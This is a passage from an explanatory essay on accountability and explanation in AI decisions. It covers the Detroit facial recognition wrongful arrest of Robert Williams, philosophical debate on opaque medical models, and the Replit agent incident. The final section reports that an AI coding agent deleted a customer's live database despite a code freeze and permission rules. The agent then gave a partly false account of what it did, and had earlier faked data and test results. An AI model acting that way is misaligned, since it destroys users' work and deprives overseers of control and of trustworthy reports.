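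The second effect is that explanations can make affected people seem to have more control than they do. Suppose the bank tells Steve that he would have got his loan with a slightly higher income. Steve did not choose the bank's rule and may have no way to earn more, but if he applies again with the same income and fails, others can easily say he knew what to do and didn't do it. Lima and colleagues worried that companies could exploit both effects to blame someone else, and called for binding regulation of developers.

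Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha later tested part of their argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies in which 1,153 participants judged harm caused by AI systems. Whether the system explained its decisions made no difference to how much participants blamed the system, its designers or its users. They blamed the designers and users more when they thought the decision was unfair or harmful. How much they blamed the system depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all.

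This is good evidence against the first worry, at least as a general rule, and equally good evidence against the hope that explanations will direct blame towards the maker. The studies did not measure blame for people in Steve's position, so the second worry remains open. It may also be the more realistic worry, because a company gains more by telling customers that they could have acted differently than by telling them to blame its software.

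Tesla made a similar argument in its defence. It had warned McGee about what Autopilot could not do, so it argued that the crash was his fault alone. The jury accepted most of that argument, but it had also heard that Tesla knew about the 23 strikeouts and let him carry on.

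## Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match

In March 2019, Detroit police received a facial recognition report naming Robert Williams as a possible shoplifter. Like the driver in the Tesla case, they had been clearly warned about their software's limits. A notice in capital letters stated that the report was neither a positive identification nor grounds for an arrest. Ten months later, they arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for a theft he had not committed.

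The fullest account of what went wrong is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Michigan filed for Williams. It gives his side, and the city later settled without admitting liability. The analyst who ran the search also described it under oath in the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023).

### From a shop video to a name

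On 2 October 2018, a man spent two minutes in a Shinola shop in Detroit and stole five watches. The cameras filmed him from above and mostly from behind, and the brim of his baseball cap shaded his face. A salesperson spoke to him face to face, in good light, for about 25 seconds.

The police did nothing with the case for five months. Then a detective picked a still from the video and requested a facial recognition search, although nobody had taken a statement from the salesperson. An analyst in the department's intelligence unit could have rejected the still as too poor in quality. But Detroit had no policy on face searches at the time, and the analyst forwarded the still to the Michigan State Police.

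Coulson, the state police analyst, searched a state collection of driving licence photos and mugshots with two algorithms, one from Rank One and one from NEC. Each returns either 243 candidates or none. An expired licence photo of Williams came ninth on Rank One's list, but he did not appear on NEC's. Coulson noticed this but did not act on it. The state also had a newer photo of him, which, according to the complaint, did not come up as a likely match. No protocol required her to look for other photos of the same person.

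Coulson compared the candidates' features with the still by eye and chose Williams as the lead. A more senior colleague reviewed her choice and agreed. That colleague could have stopped the lead, but saw only the final report, without the candidate lists or Coulson's notes. The colleague therefore could not tell from it that one of the two algorithms had not listed Williams.

### How the software ranks faces

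Face recognition software uses a neural network to turn each face into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Engineers train the network on photos of known people until pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. To search a database, the software calculates the vector of the unknown face and measures its distance from all the others. One common measure is the cosine distance:

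d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of vector a. Real vectors have a hundred or more entries, but this example uses two. If the unknown face is (0.6, 0.8), a licence photo at (0.8, 0.6) has a distance of 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, and one at (1, 0) has a distance of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The first photo ranks higher because its distance is smaller.

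*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) subtracted distances like these from 1 to get similarity scores, so a distance of 0.75 became a similarity of 25 per cent. The study's software counted two faces as a match when their similarity was above 60 per cent. The chance that two photos show the same person depends on both their similarity and how many other people's photos the software searched, so a similarity of 90 per cent does not mean a 90 per cent chance that they show the same person.

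The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts as matches. Multiplying it by the number of faces in the database gives the expected number of false candidates. With 1,000,000 faces and a rate of 1 in 100,000, a search is expected to return 10 false candidates, even if the culprit is not in the database. If the culprit is there, he is one of about 11 candidates.

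| False-match rate | False candidates among 1,000,000 faces | Share of candidates who are the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 201 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 21 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 3 |

The last column is an average over many searches, assuming that the culprit has a 50% chance of being in the database and that the software always finds him if he is there.

Michigan's lists had a fixed length, so nearly all of the 243 candidates on each had to be wrong. That is acceptable when a person will sort through the list, but it makes ninth place weak evidence. Rank One's algorithm ranked eight other photos as closer matches to the thief, and NEC's ranked at least 243 as closer.

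Error rates also differ between groups. The complaint cites a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that false-match rates could vary by a factor of 100 between countries of origin and were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people. Williams is Black. Algorithms have improved since the study was published in 2019, but it used good-quality photos, so its error rates are a poor guide to how well software identifies a shaded face under a cap.

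### Why explaining the score would not have helped

No explanation calculated from the two photos, such as a heat map showing that the nose and mouth contributed most to Williams's score, could have shown whether he was in the shop. The score depends only on those photos, so it would have been the same whether he was there or, as the complaint states, driving home from work outside Detroit.

Coulson gave a similar explanation for her own judgment. She testified that she does not look at the similarity scores, which appear below each photo, and she listed more than a dozen features that had persuaded her, including the tip of the nose, the shape of the nostrils and the pattern of facial hair. Her whole list could be accurate even if the identification was wrong, because an innocent man can look like the thief.

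A heat map might have given Coulson a reason to reject the lead, if it had shown that the score relied on a part of the face hidden in shadow. But it could not have justified an arrest.

### From a name to an arrest

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. Shinola told him that it did not want to force its employees to appear in court, so he showed six photos to a security contractor instead. She had seen the thief only in the same video. Another detective had told her that face recognition had already found a match, and she held a still from the video while she compared the photos. She picked Williams while Bussa, who knew which photo was the suspect's, stood a few feet away.

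Bussa wrote his request for an arrest warrant the same day. He reported a facial recognition "hit" and the contractor's identification, but left out that the contractor was not an eyewitness, that the still was blurred and that the matching licence had expired. No supervisor from his chain of command was in the office, so a sergeant from the timekeeping department with no investigative experience signed the request. The prosecutor's office and then a magistrate approved the request in August without seeing the video. Any of them could have asked to see it, but the request gave them little reason to.

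In September the department banned face searches for non-violent thefts. Police did not apply the new policy to the warrant they already had, and in January 2020 officers used that warrant to arrest Williams. They did not ask where he had been on the day of the theft. The next day, two investigators showed him the still, and he held it up beside his face. They realised they had the wrong man but told him they had no authority to release him. He spent about eight more hours in custody, for a total of roughly 30. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

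Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, called it "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". That is a fair description of Bussa's part, but the complaint also states that he had never been trained as a detective or taught how face recognition works, so the department had given him a duty without much of the training it required. Williams sued Bussa, the city and its police chief, but not the state police or the companies that made the software.

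### What makes evidence independent

The line-up and the match both relied on the same video, so the line-up did not independently confirm the match. The software had found Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then picked the photo that most resembled that man.

Bayes' rule shows how little this adds. It multiplies the odds that a suspect is guilty by how many times more likely the new evidence is if he is guilty than if he is innocent. In the earlier example, with 10 false candidates and an even chance that the culprit is in the database, the odds for any one candidate are 0.5 to 10, or 1 to 20. If phone records place a candidate near the shop at the time of the theft, and this is 50 times more likely for the thief than for an innocent lookalike, the odds become 50 to 20, a probability of about 71 per cent. That would justify more investigation but is too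 low for a conviction.

A person comparing faces with the video would pick an innocent lookalike almost as readily as the thief, so the multiplier is close to 1 and the odds stay near 1 to 20. Even an eyewitness to the crime is less reliable than usual after a face search, because the software has picked, from a huge number of people, one who looks like the person the witness saw.

### When to show people the software's answer

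A second person checking the match may make the same mistake as the software. Kokje and colleagues tested whether it helps to change when people see an AI's advice. Their participants, who were not experts, decided whether each pair of faces showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5 per cent of the time.

In the first experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's answer immediately or could ask for it. When they had to ask, they did so about a quarter of the time, and their overall accuracy was about the same either way. In the second, 77 people always saw the AI's answer, and the similarity score appeared either automatically or on request. Neither way of showing the score improved accuracy, and people in the first experiment, who never saw scores, did better overall. Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that a single number explains very little, but it is the explanation that many face recognition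 systems provide.

In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's answer already on the screen. For other pairs, they decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They could then change their answer.

| Type of error, as a share of all decisions | Answer shown at once | Answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct answer | 5.58% | 4.01% |
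| Accepted a wrong answer | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the AI's mistake before seeing its answer | Not applicable | 1.92% |
| Total | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The difference between the totals was not statistically significant. Deciding first seemed to reduce automation bias, since people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they saw them. But in about a quarter of the cases the AI got wrong, people had already made the same mistake, so they received no warning. When people decided first, they ended up wrong in 38 per cent of the cases the AI got wrong, compared with 28 per cent when they saw its answer from the start.

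These participants compared clear, front-facing photos, which is much easier than comparing a blurred still with hundreds of candidates. Police examiners would get different results, but they probably face the same problem, because a lookalike whom the software wrongly matches may well fool the person checking the match. Evidence that does not depend on the face, such as a phone record or an alibi, avoids this problem.

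### What Detroit agreed to change

White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports that the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) sets out the rest of the settlement, including these rules:

- Police may run face searches only when investigating certain violent crimes or first-degree home invasion.
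- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off each lead. Two commanding officers must approve any arrest that follows from it.
- The paperwork must show the original picture, its defects, the date of the matching photo and how many other photos of that person the database holds. Detectives must attach the lead report to any warrant request.
- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that independent evidence points to the suspect. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect's.
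- A face match and a line-up identification together are not enough for an arrest. Police need further independent, reliable evidence.

The department must train detectives in how the technology works and fails, including its lower accuracy for people with darker skin. Officers who break the rules face dismissal. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the department may not weaken the new protections during that time.

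The limit to serious crimes would have prevented the search that led to Williams. Where police may still search, the most valuable change is probably that the prosecutor and magistrate receive the lead report. The rules also name the people who must check that the detective has followed them, which the notice on Williams's report did not do.

It is harder to tell how many wrongful arrests the rules prevent. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* predicts that they will make such arrests less likely. There is some reason for caution, because police wrongly arrested another Detroit resident, Porcha Woodruff, in 2023 even though the intelligence unit's earlier rules had required a second examiner since April 2019. The department then changed its line-up and face recognition policies again, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial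 Recognition Lawsuit*.

The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023, and required the department to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. The audit could uncover past mistakes, but it covers only cases from before the new rules. For current cases, the department must report how many searches it runs, how many produce leads and how many investigations they help. The agreement does not expressly require it to count leads that pointed to the wrong person, though that number would best show whether the safeguards work.

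### The same mistake in other places

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed he had not been at the bank. He is suing the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing.

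In November 2026 a federal judge let the case go ahead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge has not decided whether Kilmer is liable, but at this stage he refused him qualified immunity, a defence that protects officials from many lawsuits.

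According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police already had a policy that a match was only a lead and could not establish identity on its own. Detroit has the same rule, but it also requires senior officers to approve the arrest and detectives to give prosecutors the details of the match. The Kentucky ruling suggests that such disclosure matters, because the judge saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

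Detention after a mistaken match can last much longer than the 30 hours Williams spent in custody. In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, aged 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. She was jailed for six months, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, though other reports differ. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million over the mistaken match. CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, reports in *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) that the Fargo police deny wrongdoing.

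The harm can also continue after release. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a Jacksonville man whose arrest cost him $45,000 and led to a court-ordered separation from his daughter. A judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should have been removed stayed on file. Better rules on arrests would not fix that, so a police force also needs someone responsible for correcting its records.

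### Whether police should use it at all

Detroit's police defend the technology as a source of tips, and in their statement in Fox 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement* they stress that a match alone cannot make someone a suspect. A tip can be valuable when detectives have footage of an armed robber but no name, and a wrong tip does little harm if they check it properly. The software can also improve on human judgement. Kokje and colleagues cite a study in which combining one trained examiner's judgement with an algorithm's output gave perfect accuracy on the test. Banning the software would leave police relying more on eyewitnesses, who also make mistakes.

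Williams wanted Michigan to ban police use of facial recognition completely, according to Biometric Update. His lawyers negotiated rules for using the technology, but the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) still calls police use of it "in any form" deeply problematic. By 2023, at least 20 US jurisdictions had banned their police from using it, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont. Ricardo Arroyo, the councillor who sponsored Boston's ban, argued that the technology was racially biased and had a chilling effect on civil liberties.

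More accurate software would weaken the argument about bias but not the one about civil liberties, since people may avoid a protest because the police can identify everyone there. Detroit's rules forbid live surveillance and searches based solely on someone's political views, but the department can propose loosening the rules after the four years end.

For serious crimes, requiring independent evidence before an arrest seems better than banning facial recognition, provided that officers follow the rule. A false match would then waste some of a detective's time rather than lead to an innocent person's arrest. But the Florence police reportedly had a rule against relying on a match alone, and Osorio still went to jail. A police force has a weak case for continuing to use the software if it cannot show that its officers check their leads.

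## Whether a justified medical decision needs an explained model

A doctor who acts on a model's output may need reasons besides that output, just as Detroit's police now need evidence besides a face match to make an arrest. Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor's reasons must include an explanation of the model. Babic and colleagues use two medical algorithms to argue that a hospital owes its patients a justification of the decision, not an explanation of the model.

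### A mortality predictor and an organ queue

*Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning* (2017) describes a deep neural network that Avati, Jung and colleagues trained on Stanford hospital records to find people who might benefit from palliative care, which relieves symptoms and helps seriously ill patients plan their treatment. Doctors tend to be too optimistic about such patients and often refer them late or not at all. The network estimates the chance that a patient will die in 3 to 12 months, because less than three months leaves too little time to arrange care and deaths more than a year away are hard to predict.

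The network takes in 13,654 numbers per patient, mostly counts of how often each diagnosis, procedure and prescription appeared in the past year's records. It passes them through 18 layers of 512 units and produces a probability. The researchers tested it on 22,134 patients whose records they had kept out of the training, of whom 1,606 had died. They reported that when the threshold was high enough for 90 per cent of flagged patients to be ones who died, the network found 34 per cent of the deaths. Those rates imply roughly these numbers:

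| | Died in 3 to 12 months | Lived at least 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 546 | 61 |
| Not flagged | 1,060 | 20,467 |

The other algorithm ranks people waiting for a donor organ. Babic and colleagues imagine a black-box version, but the real one, known as continuous distribution, is a formula, not a deep learning model. It gives each candidate points for factors such as medical urgency, multiplies the points by weights that people have chosen, and adds up the results.

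A patient deciding how to spend the next year benefits from an accurate forecast, but a patient in an organ queue benefits from a high score even if it is inaccurate. *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* calls the second kind of prediction "polar" and points out that it raises questions of fairness between patients that don't come up when a forecast only helps someone make their own choice.

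### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Babic and colleagues claim that explaining an algorithm is neither sufficient nor necessary for using it ethically.

There is a strong case that explaining a model is not enough to justify a decision based on it. Even if the hospital could tell a patient exactly how the network arrived at a 90 per cent chance of death, it would still have to decide whether to share the prediction at all, since it could upend what remains of the patient's life. For organ allocation, Babic and colleagues imagine a simple rule that weighs all the accepted factors properly but also penalises anyone who drives a red sports car. Everybody could understand this rule, and they would trust it less as a result.

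*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes how the US transplant network changed its rules for donor hearts in 2018 to help patients at high risk of dying on the waiting list, including those on short-term mechanical heart support. Doctors then used this support more often, but the increase was larger at some hospitals than at others, which may have made access to hearts less equal. People could read the new rule but could not tell from it whether its effects would be fair.

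Babic and colleagues argue that explanation is not necessary by comparing algorithms to paracetamol. Doctors have relied on it for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and the institutions that approve drugs. Drug trials measure what happens to people who take the drug, so by this analogy an algorithm should be tested by what happens to patients whose doctors receive its predictions. A test on old records measures only whether the predictions were right.

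### Why something happened and whether it was right

The argument depends on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Babic and colleagues give the example of John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and he can't be bothered to see his doctor. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have been tested without putting anyone else at risk.

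Methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to provide something like a motivating reason for a model's output. Babic and colleagues think these methods fail to do so, and that patients need normative reasons anyway. They compare this with an appeals court, which generally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the judge's stated reasons are sound. The trial judge may be a former prosecutor who favours the police, but the appeals court does not try to find out what actually motivated the judge.

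Avati and colleagues published explanations of their mortality network's output for two patients. For each code in a patient's record, they deleted every occurrence and measured how far the predicted probability of death fell. For an 81-year-old with a 94.6 per cent predicted chance of death, the most influential code was a history of bladder cancer, and deleting it lowered the prediction by only half a percentage point. The drops for all 15 listed factors add up to less than two percentage points. The record probably contained so many signs of serious illness that removing any one of them made little difference.

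The other patient had a predicted chance of 90.9 per cent. The number of scans contributed most to the prediction, at 22.4 points, followed by cancer that had spread to the liver, at 13.0. The scan count may well have driven the output, but it's a poor reason to talk to someone about dying, while the cancer is a good one. The patient was still alive a year later, so the network was wrong, but the cancer would still have justified the conversation.

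The same seems to hold more widely. Stanford's palliative care team reviewed the charts of 50 randomly chosen patients from the highest-scoring group and found all of them suitable for referral, including those who had lived longer than a year. Without a similar review of low-scoring patients, though, it is hard to know how much better the network was than a simpler way of picking very ill people.

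Relying on normative reasons can leave the real cause of a decision hidden, a weakness that Babic and colleagues touch on in a footnote. An appeals court would certainly care about a trial judge's motives if it learned that the judge had taken a bribe. Similarly, suppose a patient ranks low in a kidney queue because the model has picked up on his race, but the hospital can also point to a medical reason that would support the same rank. Judging the medical reason on its merits will not expose the discrimination.

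Comparing a model's results between groups might expose bias without an explanation of the model. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports such a comparison for a mortality model that Stanford's hospital doctors were already using. The model was a gradient-boosted tree, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, rather than a deep network. It performed equally well for men and women, but identified a smaller share of the high-risk patients among Hispanic or Latino men whose recorded race was "Other". The audit took 115 hours of work and could have missed any bias the doctors shared with the model, because it used their own expectations of who might die as the standard.

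### The reliability view

Some philosophers think doctors can use an unexplained model if it is reliable enough. Alex John London argues that doctors often don't know why a treatment works, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain can leave diseases undiagnosed. Medical history gives his argument some support. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

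Durán and Jongsma defend computational reliabilism in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). On this view, doctors are justified in believing a model's output if a reliable process produced it. Reliability depends not only on test scores but also on how people built, checked and maintained the model, and on whether experts think its inputs are relevant to the question. A model built to detect criminals from their faces would fail the relevance condition even if it scored well on tests.

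Durán and Jongsma also object to explanation methods directly. If a second program explains the first, users need a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a fair warning, but it seems to conflict with their view that testing can justify trust in an opaque model. By the same reasoning, testing should be able to justify trust in an opaque explanation method.

They call reliable knowledge "necessary but not sufficient" for justifying what a physician does, because people still have to deliberate about what would be good for the patient. A reliable mortality score can therefore justify the belief that a patient is in danger, but it doesn't settle whether to offer palliative care, continue chemotherapy or do both.

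At the threshold in the table, a flag is strong evidence, but the absence of one is weak evidence because the network missed about two thirds of the deaths. Death was also only a stand-in for what the hospital cared about. Nigam Shah, who helped develop the network, acknowledged in a STAT article that doctors want to know who will benefit from palliative care, but the model predicts who will die. Low (2020) reposted the article as *How AI Is Beginning To Contribute To the End of Life Conversation*.

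### Accurate advice, worse decisions

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) challenges the reliability view. He argues that even if only outcomes matter, a model's accuracy does not determine how accurately people decide when they use it.

In one of the studies he cites, Schemmer and colleagues asked people whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants gave an answer, saw the output of an AI that was 86 per cent accurate, and could then change it. They earned extra money for correct answers. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time with the AI, compared with 55.5 per cent for a control group without it. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

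Some simple algebra shows how much of a model's accuracy can be lost in this way. Suppose people working alone are right a share h of the time, the AI is right a share a of the time, and people switch to the AI's answer in a share s of their disagreements, with no talent for picking the right ones. There are only two possible answers, so one side is right in every disagreement. Cases that both get right count equally towards h and a, so the AI's surplus of wins in the disagreements is a − h. The final accuracy is

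h + s(a − h)

With h = 0.555, a = 0.86 and s = 0.28, this comes to 64 per cent, so people would gain only 28 per cent of the possible improvement. The real participants did worse than that. If they started out about as accurate as the control group, the stubbornness Buijsman blames can't fully explain the result. They must also have switched in the wrong cases, or the AI must have been less accurate on the reviews they saw.

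Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem in the other main study, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate did worse overall than those whose AI was 75 per cent accurate. They spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks, apparently because the better AI gave them less reason to think for themselves. More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones when the AI was poor, but worse when it was good.

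Telling people how accurate a model is may not fix this. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and still 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate.

Judging hotel reviews or job applications is very different from palliative care, but the clinical experiments also found doctors following bad advice and ignoring good advice. The evidence supports Buijsman's claim that accuracy is not enough, but gives less support to explanations as the remedy. He admits that most tests of current methods found little or no improvement. He thinks this is because the methods don't give people real understanding, since participants who saw explanations were no better at predicting what the model would do next. In a few studies, explanations designed to make an answer easier to check did reduce over-reliance.

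*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* adds that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. That preference could affect patient outcomes, because an accurate model doesn't help patients if their doctors ignore it.

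Buijsman's own solution is to change what the model does. He describes a system for sepsis that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that help decide between them. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis from the test results without mentioning the AI. He also describes a health insurer whose AI approves straightforward claims and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Whenever a claim is rejected, the employee who rejected it can therefore give the customer reasons.

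A mortality predictor that only prompts a conversation fits this pattern fairly well, and researchers have tested one as the paracetamol analogy requires. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports a randomised trial with 20,506 cancer patients. Clinicians received mortality predictions and nudges to talk to high-risk patients. Conversations took place in 13.5 per cent of encounters with these patients, up from 3.4 per cent. Among patients who died, the share who received cancer drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4 to 7.5 per cent.

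Penn Medicine reports that the programme did not affect hospice enrolment, deaths in hospital or the use of intensive care at the end of life. Conversations also became more common with patients the algorithm had not flagged, so the reminders may have caused some of the increase. The trial can't separate the effect of the reminders from that of the predictions, but it does show how doctors responded to the programme as a whole.

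### Reasons a patient can argue with

Patients may be entitled to more than good outcomes. Buijsman discusses Kate Vredenburgh's argument that people have a right to explanations because they need them for informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules to pursue their goals within them, and after a bad decision they need to know what went wrong to hold someone to account. Access to the data lets a patient correct a false entry in their record, but they can dispute the reasoning behind a decision only if they know what it was.

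The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that the decision needs to be explained, rather than the doctor or algorithm that made it. Babic and colleagues see justifiability as a way of carrying out this idea, and Buijsman also ends up asking whether people can explain the final decision. But Robbins thinks that if we already know which considerations are acceptable, we don't need machine learning.

Babic and colleagues reply that we can know which considerations count without knowing how much each one counts. A law school might decide to judge applicants only by their grades and test scores, and still use a model to find the best combination of the two. The reply also works for the mortality predictor, because doctors know that spreading cancer and repeated hospital stays matter but can't weigh thousands of such facts for every patient each morning.

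Self-advocacy matters a lot in the organ queue, where Tom can't challenge his rank unless he knows what it depends on. It seems less important for a patient whose doctor offers a conversation, because the patient can refuse. Patients the model misses have a stronger complaint, but they don't know that a model assessed them, and nobody has made a decision they could contest. The hospital has to answer for these misses, because it chose the threshold and the number of names its doctors receive. According to Low, the University of Pennsylvania's project sent each doctor at most six names a week, to avoid annoying them with messages.

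### What the doctor can tell the patient

The doctor is the obvious person to give the patient reasons, and can often do so without citing the model. Low describes how Samantha Wang, a Stanford doctor, kept getting emails that listed a man in his 40s among her patients most likely to die within a year. The emails gave no probabilities or reasons. He had a serious viral infection, and Wang thought he had about an even chance of doing well. When she asked him what he had thought of being on a ventilator in intensive care, and whether he would go through it again to have more time, he said he would.

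Wang had good reasons for this conversation that did not depend on the algorithm. The man had been in intensive care, had new heart and rheumatic diagnoses, and was taking more than half a dozen medicines. These were normative reasons, and the man could have disputed any of them. The email was part of her motivating reason, because without it she would not have made him a priority.

Whether doctors should tell patients about the model is a separate question. The leaders of all the projects in the article discouraged doctors from mentioning it. Wang thought it would be devastating for patients to hear that a computer had predicted their death, and Shah did not want to spend most of a 30-minute appointment on questions about an algorithm. But *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) cites a survey in which 63 per cent of US adults said it was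 very true that they would want to be notified about AI in their care. It also notes that informed consent law requires doctors to disclose whatever would matter to a reasonable patient deciding whether to accept a service.

A doctor can respect both concerns by starting the conversation without mentioning the algorithm, then answering honestly if the patient asks, "Why now?" The hospital could also tell all its patients that it uses software to help decide whom to approach. Neither step would require explaining the network's calculations.

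The decision is harder when the doctor sees no reason for concern except the flag. Ravi Parikh, who led the Pennsylvania project, told doctors that a flag alone was not a good enough reason for a conversation, because the algorithm could be wrong. His caution is understandable, but applied strictly, his rule would exclude some of the patients the tool is for. In Stanford Medicine's *How AI can improve end of life care* (2018), the palliative care doctor Stephanie Harman hoped the model would find patients "who are sicker than we realize". In a study of the Pennsylvania algorithm, 45 per cent of the patients it rated high-risk died within six months, compared with 3 per cent of those it rated low-risk. A doctor should take a high-risk rating seriously even without knowing why the patient received it.

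The flag can at least justify a closer look. Sibel Blau, a cancer doctor near Seattle, was surprised when a commercial tool flagged an elderly woman who was responding well to chemotherapy. Blau called her in, found nothing wrong and sent her home, where she collapsed from an infection that could have killed her. After the tool flagged her again, Blau asked how she was, and the woman said she was tired of the treatment and wanted to stop. She entered hospice care and died a few months later. One case can't show that the tool had detected anything, but it does show how an unexplained flag can lead a doctor to a decision justified by the patient's own reasons.

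### When the score decides

These philosophers agree about accountability more than their papers' titles suggest. They all allow some use of opaque models in medicine, and none of them would let a doctor answer a patient's complaint by pointing to the model. Babic and colleagues say the people responsible for an unjustified decision are to blame for it. They don't say who those people are, and for the mortality predictor it would depend on the complaint. Wang could justify her conversation, but she could not be expected to justify the model's lower performance for some Hispanic men or the use of death as a stand-in for need. The hospital and the model's developers would have to do that.

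The disagreement becomes serious if a decision against the patient's interests rests on the model's output. Suppose a hospital is short of intensive care beds and refuses them to anyone whose predicted chance of death is above a certain level. Babic and colleagues could accept this policy if the model were reliable and the hospital had good moral reasons for distributing beds that way. Durán and Jongsma would want people to deliberate about each result. Buijsman would advise against the policy, because the output and the decision would be nearly the same thing, and nobody could give the patient a reason that did not come from the model.

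Buijsman's argument is stronger. A hospital could defend the policy, perhaps correctly, by showing that it saves more lives overall. But about one in ten of the patients flagged in the Stanford test lived for at least another year, and a patient refused a bed would have no way to argue that they were one of them.

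## AI agents that explain their own mistakes

Unlike the models in the earlier cases, an AI agent can answer questions about its own output, because it is a language model. It is connected to tools that let it run commands and edit files, and it uses the results to choose its next step. If a user asks why it did something harmful, its reply can closely resemble the account that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database and then wrote a detailed confession that was partly false.

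### The deletion of SaaStr's database

Replit's service lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies, used it for about nine days to build an app. According to SaaStr, the live database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

Lemkin's instructions were clear. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes a file of rules requiring the agent to get explicit permission before making any change and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the live system. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

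But these instructions were only text for the model to process. Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running the app, and the agent could alter it during ordinary development work. SaaStr admits its team never imagined the databases were the same. If the model failed to follow the instructions, nothing else would stop it from deleting live data.

After some queries returned no data, the agent apparently ran db:push, a command that usually changes a database's structure to match the program's code and can delete data. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent's reply described this as a "catastrophic failure on my part" (Fortune, 2025) and gave panic at seeing empty results as the reason. At Lemkin's request, the agent also rated the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale.

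| The agent's account | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the live data | Replit's chief executive confirmed this |
| It ran db:push because it "panicked" | This rests on the agent's own output |
| It had destroyed "months of work" | Lemkin had been building the app for about nine days |
| Nobody could restore the data | Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback function |

The last claim could have done the most damage, because a customer who believed it would have given up on recovering the data. Lemkin called it a lie. A simpler explanation is that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups, which SaaStr reports was the case. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a language model always returns something, unlike a database, which returns nothing when no record matches.

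Missing documentation can't explain all of the agent's behavior, though. Lemkin said the agent had spent the previous day covering up bugs with invented data and false test results. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) adds that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

### A confession, a log and an answer

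A system log is a different kind of evidence about the deletion from the agent's own words. The software around the model writes the log automatically, recording which command ran, when, and with whose permission. The model's later answers to questions don't change the log.

A good log also records which model was running. Lemkin had switched from Claude Opus 4 to the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that makers and deployers keep changing their systems after release, so an inspector may examine a different system from the one that caused the harm. Most of the public evidence about the Replit deletion consists of Lemkin's screenshots of the agent's messages. A log could confirm that the agent ran the command, but neither the log nor the agent's confession could show why Replit had let it change live data.

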